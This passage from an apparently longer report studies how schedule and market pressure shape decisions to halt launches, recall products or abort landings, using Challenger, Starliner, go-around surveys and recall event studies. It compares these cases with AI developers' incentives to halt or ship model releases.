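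The flight record linked O-ring damage to cold, but that night the managers looked only at flights with damage, which had taken place at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. The Rogers Commission added the flights without damage, a comparison neither NASA nor Thiokol had made. O-rings were damaged on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all 4 flights at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300.

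George Hardy, a senior manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters, said he was "appalled" at the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch commit criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. He argued that the new criterion might prevent NASA from launching until April.

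Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through their sketches and photographs again until they saw they were making no progress. Then Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided, and Thiokol came back on the line to recommend a launch.

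Lund later explained to the inquiry that Thiokol was used to having to convince NASA that its boosters were ready. That evening, he said, its staff found themselves trying to prove that the motor would not work, and they couldn't. Boisjoly remembered the meeting the same way. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the inquiry, pointed out that they could never have proved it, because five of the seals held even on the fatal flight.

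This reversal of the burden of proof had the same effect as raising the stopping threshold. An unresolved doubt is enough to stop a launch when the builder must show that the launch is safe, but not when the objector must show that it is unsafe, even if the probability of disaster is quite high.

The officials with the authority to stop the launch never heard the argument. Around midnight Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme, and told him that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters. They did not mention the O-rings. Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, Allan McDonald, kept arguing for a delay, but NASA's managers told him it was not his concern.

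In the morning, inspectors measured about 8°F near the bottom of the right-hand booster, the one that later failed. They did not report it because no launch commit criterion covered surface temperature. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that the 53°F limit belonged in the criteria and that NASA would not have launched below it had he known about it. NASA had stopped Monday's launch because of wind but went ahead in the cold on Tuesday, largely because the criteria covered wind but not joint temperature. Its criteria for Artemis II covered temperatures both on the ground and in the air (KEDT, 2026).

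### Pressure to fly

NASA had published a goal of 24 shuttle flights a year by 1990. It flew nine missions in 1985 and scheduled 15 for 1986, a number the Rogers Commission thought NASA could not have reached. Some contract employees were working 72 hours a week. To get Challenger ready, technicians took 45 parts from other shuttles. NASA held Challenger's readiness review while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. Four days after the review, inspectors found O-ring erosion in that flight's boosters.

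Two missions to Jupiter planned for May 1986 were under even more pressure, because missing their launch dates meant waiting a year for the planets to line up again. They depended on a new booster, the Centaur, which had unresolved safety problems. NASA had granted several safety waivers and, in the rush, left out improvements it planned for a later military version. After the Challenger accident, NASA set aside more than $75 million to add those improvements.

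In recommendations reprinted in NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations*, the Rogers Commission blamed the country's reliance on the shuttle for "relentless pressure" to fly more often. The commission questioned everyone who had a part in the decision and found no evidence that anybody outside NASA had pressed for the launch. The pressure it described came from NASA's own promises to its customers. The commission also concluded that managers at Thiokol reversed their position to accommodate NASA, their customer.

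### A knowing gamble or a gradual drift?

One view of the accident is that managers knew the joints were dangerous and put the schedule first. The inquiry leaned towards this view. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, it concluded that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew or should have known about the hazard.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan disagreed in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published ten years after the accident. In her account, the managers mostly followed NASA's rules and did not believe they were gambling with lives. When engineers found unexpected damage, they analysed it, decided that the joint could tolerate it, and recorded their reasons. Slightly worse damage on a later flight then seemed only a small step beyond what they had already accepted.

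Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, the process by which a group comes to treat a repeated departure from its own standard as acceptable. Schedule pressure matters in her account too, but everyone took it for granted, so nobody consciously weighed it against the crew's safety.

Much of the O-ring record fits this pattern. The original designers expected no erosion. By 1984, engineers had calculated that an O-ring might lose up to 0.090 inches, and one missing 0.095 inches had held in a test. In April 1985, an O-ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed. Mulloy responded with a formal launch constraint, which was supposed to stop flights until someone had dealt with the problem. He then waived it for Challenger's final flight and each of the six flights before it.

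The damage also had a cause that seemed harmless, the leak test before each flight. Technicians checked the joints with pressurised gas, which could blow holes in the putty that shielded the O-rings from heat. As NASA raised the test pressure, the share of flights with damage in the nozzle joint rose from 12 to 56 and then 88 percent. NASA accepted this because it wanted to be sure that the seals had passed the test. Staff did not log the erosion as an anomaly, so Aldrich did not receive reports of it through the anomaly-tracking system.

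The last six months fit Vaughan's account less well. In July 1985, Boisjoly warned Lund in writing of "a catastrophe of the highest order". In October, Thiokol's Robert Ebeling began a report on the O-ring work with the word "HELP!". In December, another Thiokol engineer, Brian Russell, proposed marking the problem as closed although nobody had fixed it. He later told the inquiry that NASA had requested this. These engineers had not come to see the damage as normal. But their warnings did not get far up the hierarchy, so Vaughan may still be right about many of the managers.

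The two accounts suggest different remedies. A manager who knowingly trades safety for the schedule may estimate p, the probability of a serious defect, fairly well but set too high a threshold for stopping. Reducing the penalty for delay would help. In Vaughan's account, the manager's estimate of p has fallen a little with every safe flight, so the manager might go ahead even if stopping carried almost no penalty. Making exceptions harder to grant would then help more. The Rogers Commission complained that nothing required managers at all levels to consider waivers of launch constraints. The two causes can also reinforce each other, because a tight schedule gives people a reason to accept a reassuring analysis.

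### Lucky escapes

Feynman compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, because managers took each safe return as a sign that the next flight would be less risky. A safe return is only weak evidence of that. If engineers think it equally likely that a damaged seal destroys the shuttle one time in five or one time in a hundred, one safe flight with damage should lower the probability of the one-in-five risk only from 50 to 45 percent. Seven such flights should lower it to 18 percent, which still leaves a risk of about 4.5 percent on the next flight. This calculation also assumes that the next flight is like the others, and Challenger's launch was about 20 degrees colder than any earlier one.

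Experiments suggest that people take more comfort from luck than they should. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, define near-misses as events in which chance helped to avert a failure. In one study, people rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near-miss or a failure. They judged the manager more kindly after a near-miss than after a failure. In a second experiment, participants received data on the risk of failure, and only one group also read a paragraph about near-misses (Dillon and Tinsley, online supplement). That group was more willing to take the risky option.

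Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk people calculate from the risk they feel. Managers count a near-miss as a success, so they feel safer. In Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, participants made hypothetical decisions on a screen, so the results are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in a real control room.

The effect of a near-miss depends on how people see it. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) quotes a study by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, which found that people who saw a near-miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and made riskier decisions. Those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened became more careful.

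NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 after a similar series of near misses. Insulating foam had often broken off the fuel tank during launches without causing a disaster, and managers had come to treat it mainly as a maintenance problem. On Columbia's final launch, a piece of foam damaged the left wing, and the shuttle broke up during re-entry, killing all seven people aboard.

NASA eventually took the more careful view of a near miss with Boeing's Starliner capsule. Starliner left for the International Space Station in June 2024 on its first test flight with a crew. The flight was due to last 8 to 14 days, but propulsion problems extended it to 93, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* (2026). The capsule lost its ability to manoeuvre as it approached the station but regained control before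 docking, and nobody was hurt.

In February 2026, NASA nevertheless classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, partly because of what could have happened. In a statement reproduced in NASA Watch's *Boeing Starliner* (2026), the agency blamed leadership mistakes and a breakdown in culture as well as hardware failures and gaps in testing. Isaacman said that NASA's aim of keeping two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering decisions, according to Particle.news' *NASA Releases Starliner Test Findings, Declares Type A Mishap*. If so, a policy meant to make NASA less dependent on a single supplier created some of the pressure to carry on.

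### Landings that pilots should abandon

Airline rules generally require a crew to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, meaning that the aircraft is, for example, too fast, off course or not yet set up for landing when it descends past a certain height. That height is usually 1,000 feet in cloud and 500 feet in clear weather. The crew then climbs away and tries again, which is called a go-around.

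Crews hardly ever comply with the rule to abandon an unstable approach. According to *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a report for the Flight Safety Foundation, up to 4 percent of approaches are unstable, and pilots abandon about 3 percent of those. The report cites a study of 16 years of runway excursions, in which aircraft run off the runway. The study found that abandoning the landing, known as a go-around, could have prevented 83 percent of them.

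Going around can also be dangerous. Crews report that one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. An airline that made its crews abandon every slightly unstable approach might replace one risk with another.

Researchers surveyed 2,340 pilots to find out why they continue unstable approaches. Pilots who had both gone around and landed from an unstable approach in the last five years were randomly assigned one of the two events to recall, so differences between the groups should come mostly from the situations, not from the kind of pilot. The table compares their answers, with scores out of 6.

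| | Recalled a go-around | Recalled landing anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the instability risky or unmanageable | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| Expected company support for a go-around | 5.06 | 4.95 |
| Felt passenger pressure to land | 3.61 | 3.80 |
| Felt afterwards that the decision was right | 5.74 | 3.51 |
| Said the company reprimands pilots for going around | 7% | 4% |
| Said the company reprimands pilots for landing from an unstable approach | 50% | 45% |

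The clearest difference by far between the pilots who went around and those who landed was how dangerous the approach seemed when they made the decision. This was partly because the pilots who went around had met worse conditions. They reported wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, in 20 percent of cases, compared with 13 percent for those who landed. But the pilots who landed had also talked less about what was wrong, and fewer than half of them had discussed going around. Many later regretted landing. The pilots were often recalling events from three years earlier, so hindsight may have affected their answers.

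Pilots in both groups expected their company to support a go-around, and very few said it would reprimand them for one. Pressure from colleagues was a little stronger among those who landed, at 1.81 on a four-point scale compared with 1.55 for the other group, but neither figure is high. Many pilots also thought the rules were unrealistic. They felt they could correct their speed and rate of descent as late as about 500 feet, so they thought a rule that applied from 1,000 feet required pointless go-arounds. Most of their unstable approaches ended in a normal landing, which would have reinforced this opinion. Blajev and Curtis think these are the conditions for Vaughan's normalization of deviance.

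Airline managers seemed to take little interest, as only 164 of the 880 visitors to a separate survey for them completed it. Blajev and Curtis want managers to set targets for compliance and to follow up every landing from an unstable approach without punishing the crew. This no-blame follow-up is untested. It might reveal more information, but the survey gives a reason to doubt that removing blame is enough, because crews already faced almost no blame for going around. A couple of airlines reported compliance close to 100 percent, so the usual rate is not inevitable.

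According to the report, the most promising measure is an automatic warning when an approach is unstable. It would work much like the sequencer that stopped the Artemis II rehearsal, except that the pilots would still decide whether to go around. Blajev and Curtis also favour some flexibility, if the crew agrees on it before the descent. For example, a rule might require a go-around if the aircraft has not touched down within seven seconds of crossing the start of the runway. On a long, dry runway, the crew could agree to allow ten. Mulloy's waivers also adjusted a limit, but he granted them one flight at a time, with a launch date approaching.

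They also recommend that crew members call out the state of the aircraft at set points on every approach. If the rules require a call only when something is wrong, silence may mean that a pilot noticed nothing or was afraid to contradict the captain. A launch poll avoids this problem because every station has to answer. At the end of the Challenger teleconference, Reinartz asked only whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly, who did disagree, testified that nobody had polled him.

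### How far the comparison with AI holds

An AI developer's safety framework tries to do the job of launch commit criteria, but its limits are much harder to measure. Engineers agree on how to measure temperature and can chill a seal to 30°F as often as they like, but AI researchers have no agreed unit for a model's willingness to deceive.

A developer with an ambiguous test result shortly before a release is in a position much like Thiokol's on the evening before the 1986 Challenger launch, the case here in which NASA did worst. There was no agreed limit for joint temperature, there was little data, and the outcome depended on who had to prove their case. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alerts in training and internal use puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. Its release procedure gives objectors less power than a launch countdown does, since a single station can stop a countdown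 but the Safety Advisory Group cannot block a release.

A launch operator also rarely has a rival ready to launch in its place. NASA did not lose customers to a competitor when Artemis II slipped from February to March. Bad weather also clears by itself, whereas an anomaly in a model remains until somebody finds the cause. For both reasons, a launch operator usually gives up less by scrubbing a launch than an AI developer does by halting a release. Competition did exist in the Challenger case, but it partly favoured safety. Boisjoly warned in July 1985 that NASA might give the booster contract to another company if Thiokol did not solve the O-ring problem in time.

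A failed launch is visible within seconds, and investigators can often trace the cause to a particular part. But the harm from a defective AI model may be spread over many users and several months, and some of it may never be discovered. A developer could therefore count a long series of releases as successes when some of them were near-misses or caused harm.

Market penalties alone can't easily explain why pilots continue about 97 percent of unstable approaches instead of going around. A go-around usually takes minutes, the airline seldom objects, and the pilots would be in the crash themselves. They continue mostly because they don't believe that this particular approach is dangerous. AI developers lose far more by stopping and bear a smaller share of the harm, so penalties probably influence them more. But a developer that has grown used to harmless anomalies might release the next model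 even if it would lose nothing by halting.

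## What do markets do to companies that delay or recall a product?

When a company misses a launch date, investors typically cut its market value by 4 or 5 percent. When it recalls a product that is already on sale, the loss is usually less than 1 percent. Halting an AI release over a safety problem resembles both cases, because the product is late and may also be defective.

### Late products

Hendricks and Singhal (1997), in *Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm*, examined 101 companies that announced between 1984 and 1991 that they would miss a promised launch date. Over the day of the announcement and the day before, the average abnormal return was −5.25 percent, a loss of $119.3 million per company in 1991 dollars. Losses were larger in competitive industries and smaller for large, diversified companies, to which one late product matters less. Some evidence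 also suggested that companies did better if they estimated the length of the delay, perhaps because customers who don't know whether a product will ever arrive have more reason to buy a different one.

*Intra-Industry Effects of Delayed New Product Introductions* (Chen, Chung and colleagues, 2007) repeated the analysis with 324 announcements from 1989 to 1997. The average two-day loss was 11.40 percent but the median was only 4.06 percent, so some very large losses must have raised the average. Drug and biotechnology companies made more than a third of the announcements, and such a company may depend on a single product. When Centocor announced in April 1992 that US regulators lacked enough data to approve its septic-shock drug, its shares fell 41 percent in a day. Investors had learned that the drug might never reach the market, so most of that loss probably reflected a lower estimate of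 the drug's value rather than a penalty for delay.

When a company announced a delay, its rivals' shares fell by 0.28 percent on average. Because there were many rivals, their combined loss of $179 million exceeded the $122 million that the late company itself lost, both at 1989 prices. Chen, Chung and colleagues conclude that investors often take one company's delay as a sign of trouble across the industry. A delay can also help a rival, as in 1995, when Intel's shares rose about 3 percent after Advanced Micro Devices announced that its competing K5 chip would be late.

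Rivals did better in competitive and fast-growing industries. Frontier AI is both, so a developer that halts a release can't count on its rivals suffering too. But if investors think the same anomaly could appear in every company's models, they may value all the companies lower, and the developer that stopped would be at less of a disadvantage when it next raised money.

The damage from a delay also appears in company accounts. In *The Effect of Product Introduction Delays on Operating Performance*, Hendricks and Singhal (2008) followed 450 listed companies over the three years around a delay. Return on assets (profit relative to everything the company owns) fell by a median of 2.70 to 3.44 percent relative to its expected level, depending on the method. Sales relative to assets fell by 5.92 to 10.99 percent. Singhal explained in an account published by Georgia Tech that software and hardware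 have short lives, and that a late drug loses part of its patent protection while doctors start prescribing something else. The delay may not have caused the whole decline, since a company that is already struggling is more likely to miss a date.

A company's share price rises much less when it launches a product than it falls when it delays one. Grube, Maier and Bijmolt (2025), in *Product introduction events and stock returns*, combined 1,024 estimates from 58 studies and found an average gain of 0.69 percent, more of which came before the event than after. Investors buy in anticipation, so the share price already includes much of the new product's value by the launch date, and a halt removes some of it. A developer that announces a release date therefore stands to lose more market value if it halts the release.

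The first delay seems to do the most damage to a company's market value. Mitchell (2023), in *Event studies on the market value effects of new product introduction delays*, found that investors reacted worse to the first postponement of Boeing's 787 airliner, in 2007, than to a further delay in 2009. Boeing's suppliers also lost value, including those not involved in the 787. If AI investors react similarly, a developer that has never halted a release stands to lose the most from halting one.

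### Recalls

Jarrell and Peltzman (1985) studied drug and car recalls and estimated that shareholders lost about twelve times the direct cost of repairs and destroyed inventory. Economists often interpret the excess as lost reputation, which *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation* (Jovanovic, 2021) puts at 8.3 percent of a firm's value.

A loss that arrives with a recall gives a company a reason to make safer products, and some researchers have argued that such losses deter misconduct well enough to make further regulation unnecessary. But once a company has sold a defective product, the same loss gives the company a reason not to recall it.

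Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) also cast doubt on the car result when they re-examined the same kind of recalls and found little reliable evidence of unusual shareholder losses.

Later studies mostly find small losses. *Product Recall* (Astvansh, Antia and Tellis, 2024), a review of the marketing research, reports average losses from 0.24 to 17.36 percent, the largest in a study of Firestone tyres and the Ford Explorer. A few studies found no significant reaction, and one found a gain of 6.06 percent. The table lists four of the samples the review describes alongside the two studies of delays.

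| News | Sample | Trading days measured | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late product | 101 companies, 1984–1991 | 2 | −5.25% |
| Late product | 324 announcements, 1989–1997 | 2 | −11.40% |
| Car recall | 105 recalls, 2005–2012 | 2 | −0.89% |
| Car recall | 55 recalls, 2005–2012 | 2 | −0.37% |
| Car recall | 612 recalls, 2009–2019 | 3 | −0.22% |
| Recall of drugs, food, appliances or toys | 94 recalls, 2010–2012 | 3 | −0.45% |

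When Astvansh and colleagues wrote their review, nobody had combined the recall studies statistically. Sikdar (2024) has since done so for voluntary recalls in *From Product Recalls to Recovery* and found that markets typically react negatively. The reaction is milder in countries where people are less comfortable with uncertainty and harsher in countries that accept large differences in power.

Much of the gap between the penalties for delays and recalls probably comes from differences in the samples. Car recalls are frequent, and most of them concern a few models from a very large company. The studies of delays include small companies with one important product, and Chen, Chung and colleagues counted only delays that the *Wall Street Journal* had reported. Even so, if AI investors behave the same way, a developer has an incentive to release a model and withdraw it later rather than hold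 it back, because it can expect a smaller penalty.

### Recalling before anyone is hurt

Chen, Ganesan and Liu (2009) examined whether investors reward a company for acting early, using 153 US recalls of consumer goods from 1996 to 2007. They called a recall proactive if the company announced it before any report of a safety incident, and passive if at least one report had come first. On the day of the announcement, the average abnormal return was −0.59 percent for proactive recalls and +0.097 percent for passive ones, the latter statistically indistinguishable from zero.

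Their explanation is that investors can't inspect the product, so they infer the danger from what the company does. Recalls are expensive, and a company whose product has injured no one could have waited. When it recalls the product anyway, investors conclude that it expects heavy losses. Outsiders make the same inference about a cautious AI developer and so think its model is much worse than it is.

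Timing could also explain why proactive recalls appear to draw a larger penalty. Suppose that a certain defect reduces any company's value by 1 percent. If the company recalls the product before anyone is hurt, it loses the full 1 percent on the day of the recall. If injuries come first, it may lose 0.8 percent when they are reported and only 0.2 percent at the recall. A one-day event study would then show a penalty five times as large for the proactive company, although both lost the same amount. To rule this out, researchers would have to add up the losses from the first injury report onwards.

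Companies also choose when to recall, and those with good reputations were less likely to do so proactively. The proactive group may therefore have contained weaker companies that investors would have treated harshly anyway. However, a company's reputation made no difference to how its shares reacted in the study, which is a reason to doubt this explanation.

But another of its findings is that shares did better when the recalled product was more hazardous, which fits the signalling explanation poorly. If investors punish proactive recalls because they infer a serious danger, shares should do worse when the danger is obviously serious. Perhaps investors were relieved that the company had removed a source of lawsuits.

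The evidence from cars mostly favours acting before the regulator does. Gao, Xie, Wang and Wilbur (2015), who studied the 105 recalls in the table, found a larger loss when the US road-safety regulator initiated the recall than when the manufacturer did. Astvansh and Eshghi (2023), who studied the 612 recalls, found that the loss grew with the length of the regulator's investigation.

Eilert and colleagues (2017) studied how long carmakers took to issue recalls, using 381 investigations by the same regulator between 1999 and 2012, of which 201 led to a recall. The more severe the problem, the longer the carmaker took. This tendency was weaker for brands with a reputation for reliability and for brands with many recent recalls, and stronger for brands with a wide range of models. Severe problems may take longer to diagnose, but that wouldn't explain why a brand's reputation mattered. On average,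 share prices did not react significantly to a recall, but investors punished carmakers that took longer.

These results are compatible if the penalty depends on what outsiders already know. When a regulator is investigating publicly, investors have begun to price in a recall, and delaying it increases the penalty. But if only the company knows about the defect, investors learn the bad news from the recall. An AI developer that finds an anomaly in its own tests is in this second position, so it faces the larger penalty for stopping early.

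A company that expects such a penalty may also investigate possible defects less thoroughly. *Before It's Too Late* models a manufacturer that chooses how much to investigate a possible defect and when to recall. The model predicts that the manufacturer will consider a late recall if it notices the defect early, if publicity would badly hurt its sales, or if its profit per product is high relative to the cost of recalling one. According to an account of the same model, a manufacturer that would consider delaying also investigates less, and less still when the defect is more likely to require a recall. Data from the car industry support the predictions. In the earlier worked example, a developer avoided testing because documented findings raised its liability, and the prospect of lost sales can have a similar effect.

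A company's statements can change the reaction, but the evidence conflicts on whether apologies help. Sikdar studied 120 recalls in eight countries and found that an apology generally softened the fall in the share price, especially when the recall was severe. Borah and Tellis (2016) found that when a carmaker apologised in its advertising, online complaints about one model did more damage to its other models and to rival brands. An apology may reassure people who already know about the problem but alert others to it.

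### Waiting for a rival to go first

Carmakers' recalls tend to come in groups. In *Hiding in the Herd*, Mukherjee, Ball and colleagues (2022) analysed 3,117 car recalls from 1966 to 2013 using a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of further events. They estimated that 73 percent of recalls occurred in clusters. A typical cluster began after 16 days without a recall, lasted 34 days and consisted of a leading recall followed by 7.6 others.

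Markets penalize companies more for leading a cluster of recalls than for following. Over the seven trading days starting the day before the announcement, companies lost an average of 0.89 percent on leading recalls and 0.22 percent on following ones. Mukherjee and colleagues put the extra penalty for leading at up to 67 percent. The leader's penalty grew with the time since the last cluster, and a follower's advantage over the leader shrank the longer it waited to announce its own recall.

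They explain the pattern with a game between two companies that both have a defective product on sale. Keeping it on sale costs each company something in every period. After one company recalls its product, the other should follow immediately, because its penalty will only grow. Until then, each has a reason to hope the other will go first.

The average company in the sample was worth about $30 billion, so the losses come to roughly $267 million for leading a recall and $66 million for following one. Suppose there is an even chance that a rival will recall within a month, and that the penalty for leading stays the same. Waiting a month then saves the company about $100 million on average, which is half the difference. It should wait unless a month with the defect costs it more than that, counting harm to customers only to the extent that the company has to pay for it.

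Some clusters may have more innocent explanations, but a shared fault can't explain most of them. If companies were using the same supplier, or checking the same part after another company's recall, followers would usually recall the same kind of component as the leader. At least one follower did so in only 81 of the 266 clusters, or 30 percent. For example, about a third of the clusters that began with a brake recall included another brake recall. A burst of activity by the regulator could still explain some clusters.

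The direction of the result is more credible than its exact size. In a simpler test, a recall raised the chance of another one five days later by 7.7 percent, with smaller effects on other days, which is a modest influence if most recalls really occur in clusters. The share-price figures also vary surprisingly little. Over the seven days, every abnormal return in the sample was between −1.21 and +0.25 percent, although a carmaker's shares often move by more than that in a single day for no particular reason.

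Other studies found effects in the same direction. Javadinia, Gill and Jayachandran (2023) examined 497 large car recalls from 2007 to 2019 and found a milder reaction when recent recalls elsewhere in the industry were more prominent. *Recall Campaign Timing* (Kumar, Steven and Guntuka, 2025) used US data from 2010 to 2015 and found that companies benefited from recalling after their competitors, with diminishing returns. But it also found that the first company to recall had a sales advantage, and that companies suffered if they were slow to offer a fix. Customers may therefore value a quick recall more than investors do.

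Stopping first is harder for an AI developer than for a carmaker, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and they announce halts much less often than carmakers announce recalls. A developer with a worrying result will rarely be able to announce its halt soon after another one, and if the carmakers' pattern holds, the long gap since the last halt will make its penalty larger. If it suspects that rivals' models have the same problem, it also has a reason to wait for one of them to disclose it first, and they have the same reason to wait.

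### General Motors and the cost of being found out

General Motors waited more than a decade to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch. The switch, used in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other GM cars, could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. Engineers found the problem in 2001 while developing an earlier model. In 2005 the company rejected a better switch that would have added about 90 cents to the cost of each car. It began recalling cars over the switch in February 2014, and the total eventually reached about 2.6 million. Roddel (2021), in *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties*, puts the death toll at 124.

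GM's main penalties and settlements came to about $2.1 billion. The company forfeited $900 million under an agreement with the US Justice Department and paid the road-safety regulator a $35 million fine. Its compensation fund awarded victims and their families $594.5 million, and GM set aside another $575 million to settle with shareholders and other claimants. GM's shares fell by more than a tenth between early March and mid-April 2014 but had regained most of the loss by the end of June.

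GM was worth nearly $60 billion in early March 2014, so these payments amounted to about 3.5 percent of its value. If an early recall had cost GM 0.89 percent of its value, the average for a leading recall, getting caught would have cost about four times as much. Hiding the defect would have made financial sense only if the chance of exposure was below about one in four.

But GM also gained by paying late. If a company discounts future costs at 8 percent a year, a bill due ten years later counts for 46 percent of its amount. The chance of exposure above which hiding the defect loses money then rises to about 55 percent. This rough comparison ignores lost sales and smaller settlements, and it treats repairs as a cost GM had to pay either way, although an earlier recall would have covered fewer cars.

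Delaying the recall also shifted its cost from one group of shareholders to another. Shareholders in 2005 would have paid for an early recall, but GM's 2009 bankruptcy wiped out its existing shareholders, and the owners of the reorganised company bore the cost of the settlements. A manager serving the 2005 shareholders therefore had little financial reason to worry about what the company might have to pay in 2014.

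GM's staff may never have made such a calculation. Anton Valukas, the lawyer who led the company's internal inquiry, found that engineers had classified the stalling as a customer convenience issue rather than a safety issue. That is closer to Vaughan's account of the Challenger launch than to a knowing gamble.

Toyota's late recall over unintended acceleration, which Roddel links to 37 deaths, suggests that GM was not unique. Investors mark down companies that fail to report defects in time, but they can do so only after someone finds out. Death and injury records eventually helped expose the defect in GM's switch. When someone uses an AI model to commit fraud or write malicious code, the victim may never learn that a model was involved, so the developer may be less likely than a carmaker to be found out.

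### How far the figures apply to AI

Event studies include only the delays and recalls that companies announced. Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001) found that 47 percent of 123 important software products announced between 1985 and 1995 arrived more than three months late, so many delays can't have surprised anyone. Delays that made the news were probably worse than average, which would make the measured penalty too large. But the data may also be missing the largest penalties, because a company that expects a recall to be ruinous has the strongest reason to avoid one.

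Companies also have considerable control over when they announce a recall. Astvansh and colleagues found in US Food and Drug Administration records that companies took an average of 61 days to recall a product after learning of a possible defect. Some acted on the same day, and one took 895 days. Xie (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Disclosure Timing*, found that carmakers delayed large safety recalls when they had long-term debt to refinance. A company that picks a good moment to announce bad news will show a smaller loss than one that has to announce it immediately, as an AI developer may have to if it finds an anomaly days before a launch.

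The size of the loss also depends on how long after the announcement it is measured. In the study by Mukherjee and colleagues, the losses on both leading and following recalls had shrunk to almost nothing after 30 trading days. A long-term shareholder could ignore a loss that disappears in six weeks, but a company that has to borrow or sell shares during that time can't, which may be why Xie's carmakers put their refinancing first. An AI developer in the middle of a funding round would be in the same position.

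Lasting declines are hard to detect because returns are noisier over longer windows. If a share's abnormal return typically varies by 2 percent a day, its total over 30 days varies by about 11 percent. Even an average across 324 companies then has a standard error of about 0.6 percent. Chen, Chung and colleagues found that companies with delayed products lost another 1.19 percent in the 30 days after the announcement, which is too small relative to that error to establish a lasting decline.

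An event study that ends a few days after a recall can also miss the recall's benefits. Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert (2013) studied 27 car makes from 1995 to 2011. After a make recalled a larger share of its cars, it tended to have fewer injuries and recalls, apparently because the company had improved its products.

The studies also cover only companies with listed shares, so, as Mitchell notes, they don't show how a delay affects an unlisted company. A private investor who can question the managers in confidence about the test results may react less to a halt than the share market would. But a private developer with a few large backers could lose a whole funding round if a halt alarms one of them.

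To recall a car, the manufacturer has to make new parts and persuade owners to visit a garage, whereas an AI developer can restore an earlier model on its own servers within about a day. *What Is and Isn't a Product Recall* (Astvansh, Antia and Tellis, 2024) points out that software has already blurred the meaning of a recall for products such as electric cars. Investors may treat an overnight correction as routine maintenance, and a developer can sometimes make one without announcing it.

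Low correction costs strengthen the case for releasing a model and fixing it later, provided the harm builds up slowly and somebody notices it. They help little if a model assists a serious attack in its first week, because most of the harm would occur before the developer could withdraw the model. A halt is still the better choice in that case under the earlier formula, but the share market's mild penalties for recalls would make releasing first look like the cheaper mistake.

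## Do earnings targets and deadlines make organisations less careful?

Falls in share prices show that investors penalise delays, and many managers admit that they change their behaviour to avoid the penalty. For *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) asked 401 financial executives in late 2003 what a company might do if it looked likely to miss its earnings target near the end of a quarter. About 80 percent said it would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55 percent said it would put off a new project even if that sacrificed a small amount of value. Only 8 percent said it would change its accounting assumptions.

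Another question isolated the effect of the target. Executives considered a hypothetical company that pays 12 percent for its capital and is offered a project that returns 16 percent at the usual risk. On average, they put the chance of going ahead at 80 percent if the company would still meet analysts' forecasts, and at 59 percent if the project would push earnings below the forecast.

Executives fear missing an earnings target by even a small amount, and sixty percent agreed that outsiders might then suspect unknown problems at the company. *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, reports that Graham compared a missed target to seeing a single cockroach and knowing there are a hundred behind the wall. An AI developer that halts a release without explanation invites the same suspicion.

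These answers are to hypothetical questions, none of them about safety, and only one in ten of the executives surveyed responded. The closest topic to safety was maintenance, which the survey grouped with research and advertising. The executives also said they would delay projects to save money, whereas an AI developer is tempted to release early. In both cases, people are willing to give up something valuable that outsiders can't see in order to meet a visible target or deadline.

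The executives' reluctance to adjust the accounts may be a response to regulation. Rajgopal thought the law passed after the Enron accounting scandal had made companies wary of even legal accounting choices, so they cut maintenance and investment instead. One executive explained that auditors can second-guess a company's accounting but can't easily challenge its ordinary business decisions.

### Injuries at companies that just meet their forecasts

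Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, examined whether this pressure affects workplace injuries. They matched US injury records from 2002 to 2011 with the earnings of 868 companies, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. They singled out companies that met analysts' earnings-per-share forecasts or beat them by no more than two cents, because earlier research had found that such companies are more likely to have managed their earnings to meet the forecasts.

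The median workplace in this group had 4.24 injuries per 100 employees, compared with 3.69 elsewhere. That is five or six extra injuries at a plant with 1,000 workers. Caskey and Ozel put the difference at roughly 12 percent in their own summary, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017).

The researchers found signs of two causes for the extra injuries. Employees at these companies produced more, and a 10 percent rise in output per employee was associated with about 1 percent more injuries than at other companies. Injuries also rose where companies cut discretionary spending. The cuts plausibly fell on training and supervision, but this is a guess because companies don't publish their safety budgets.

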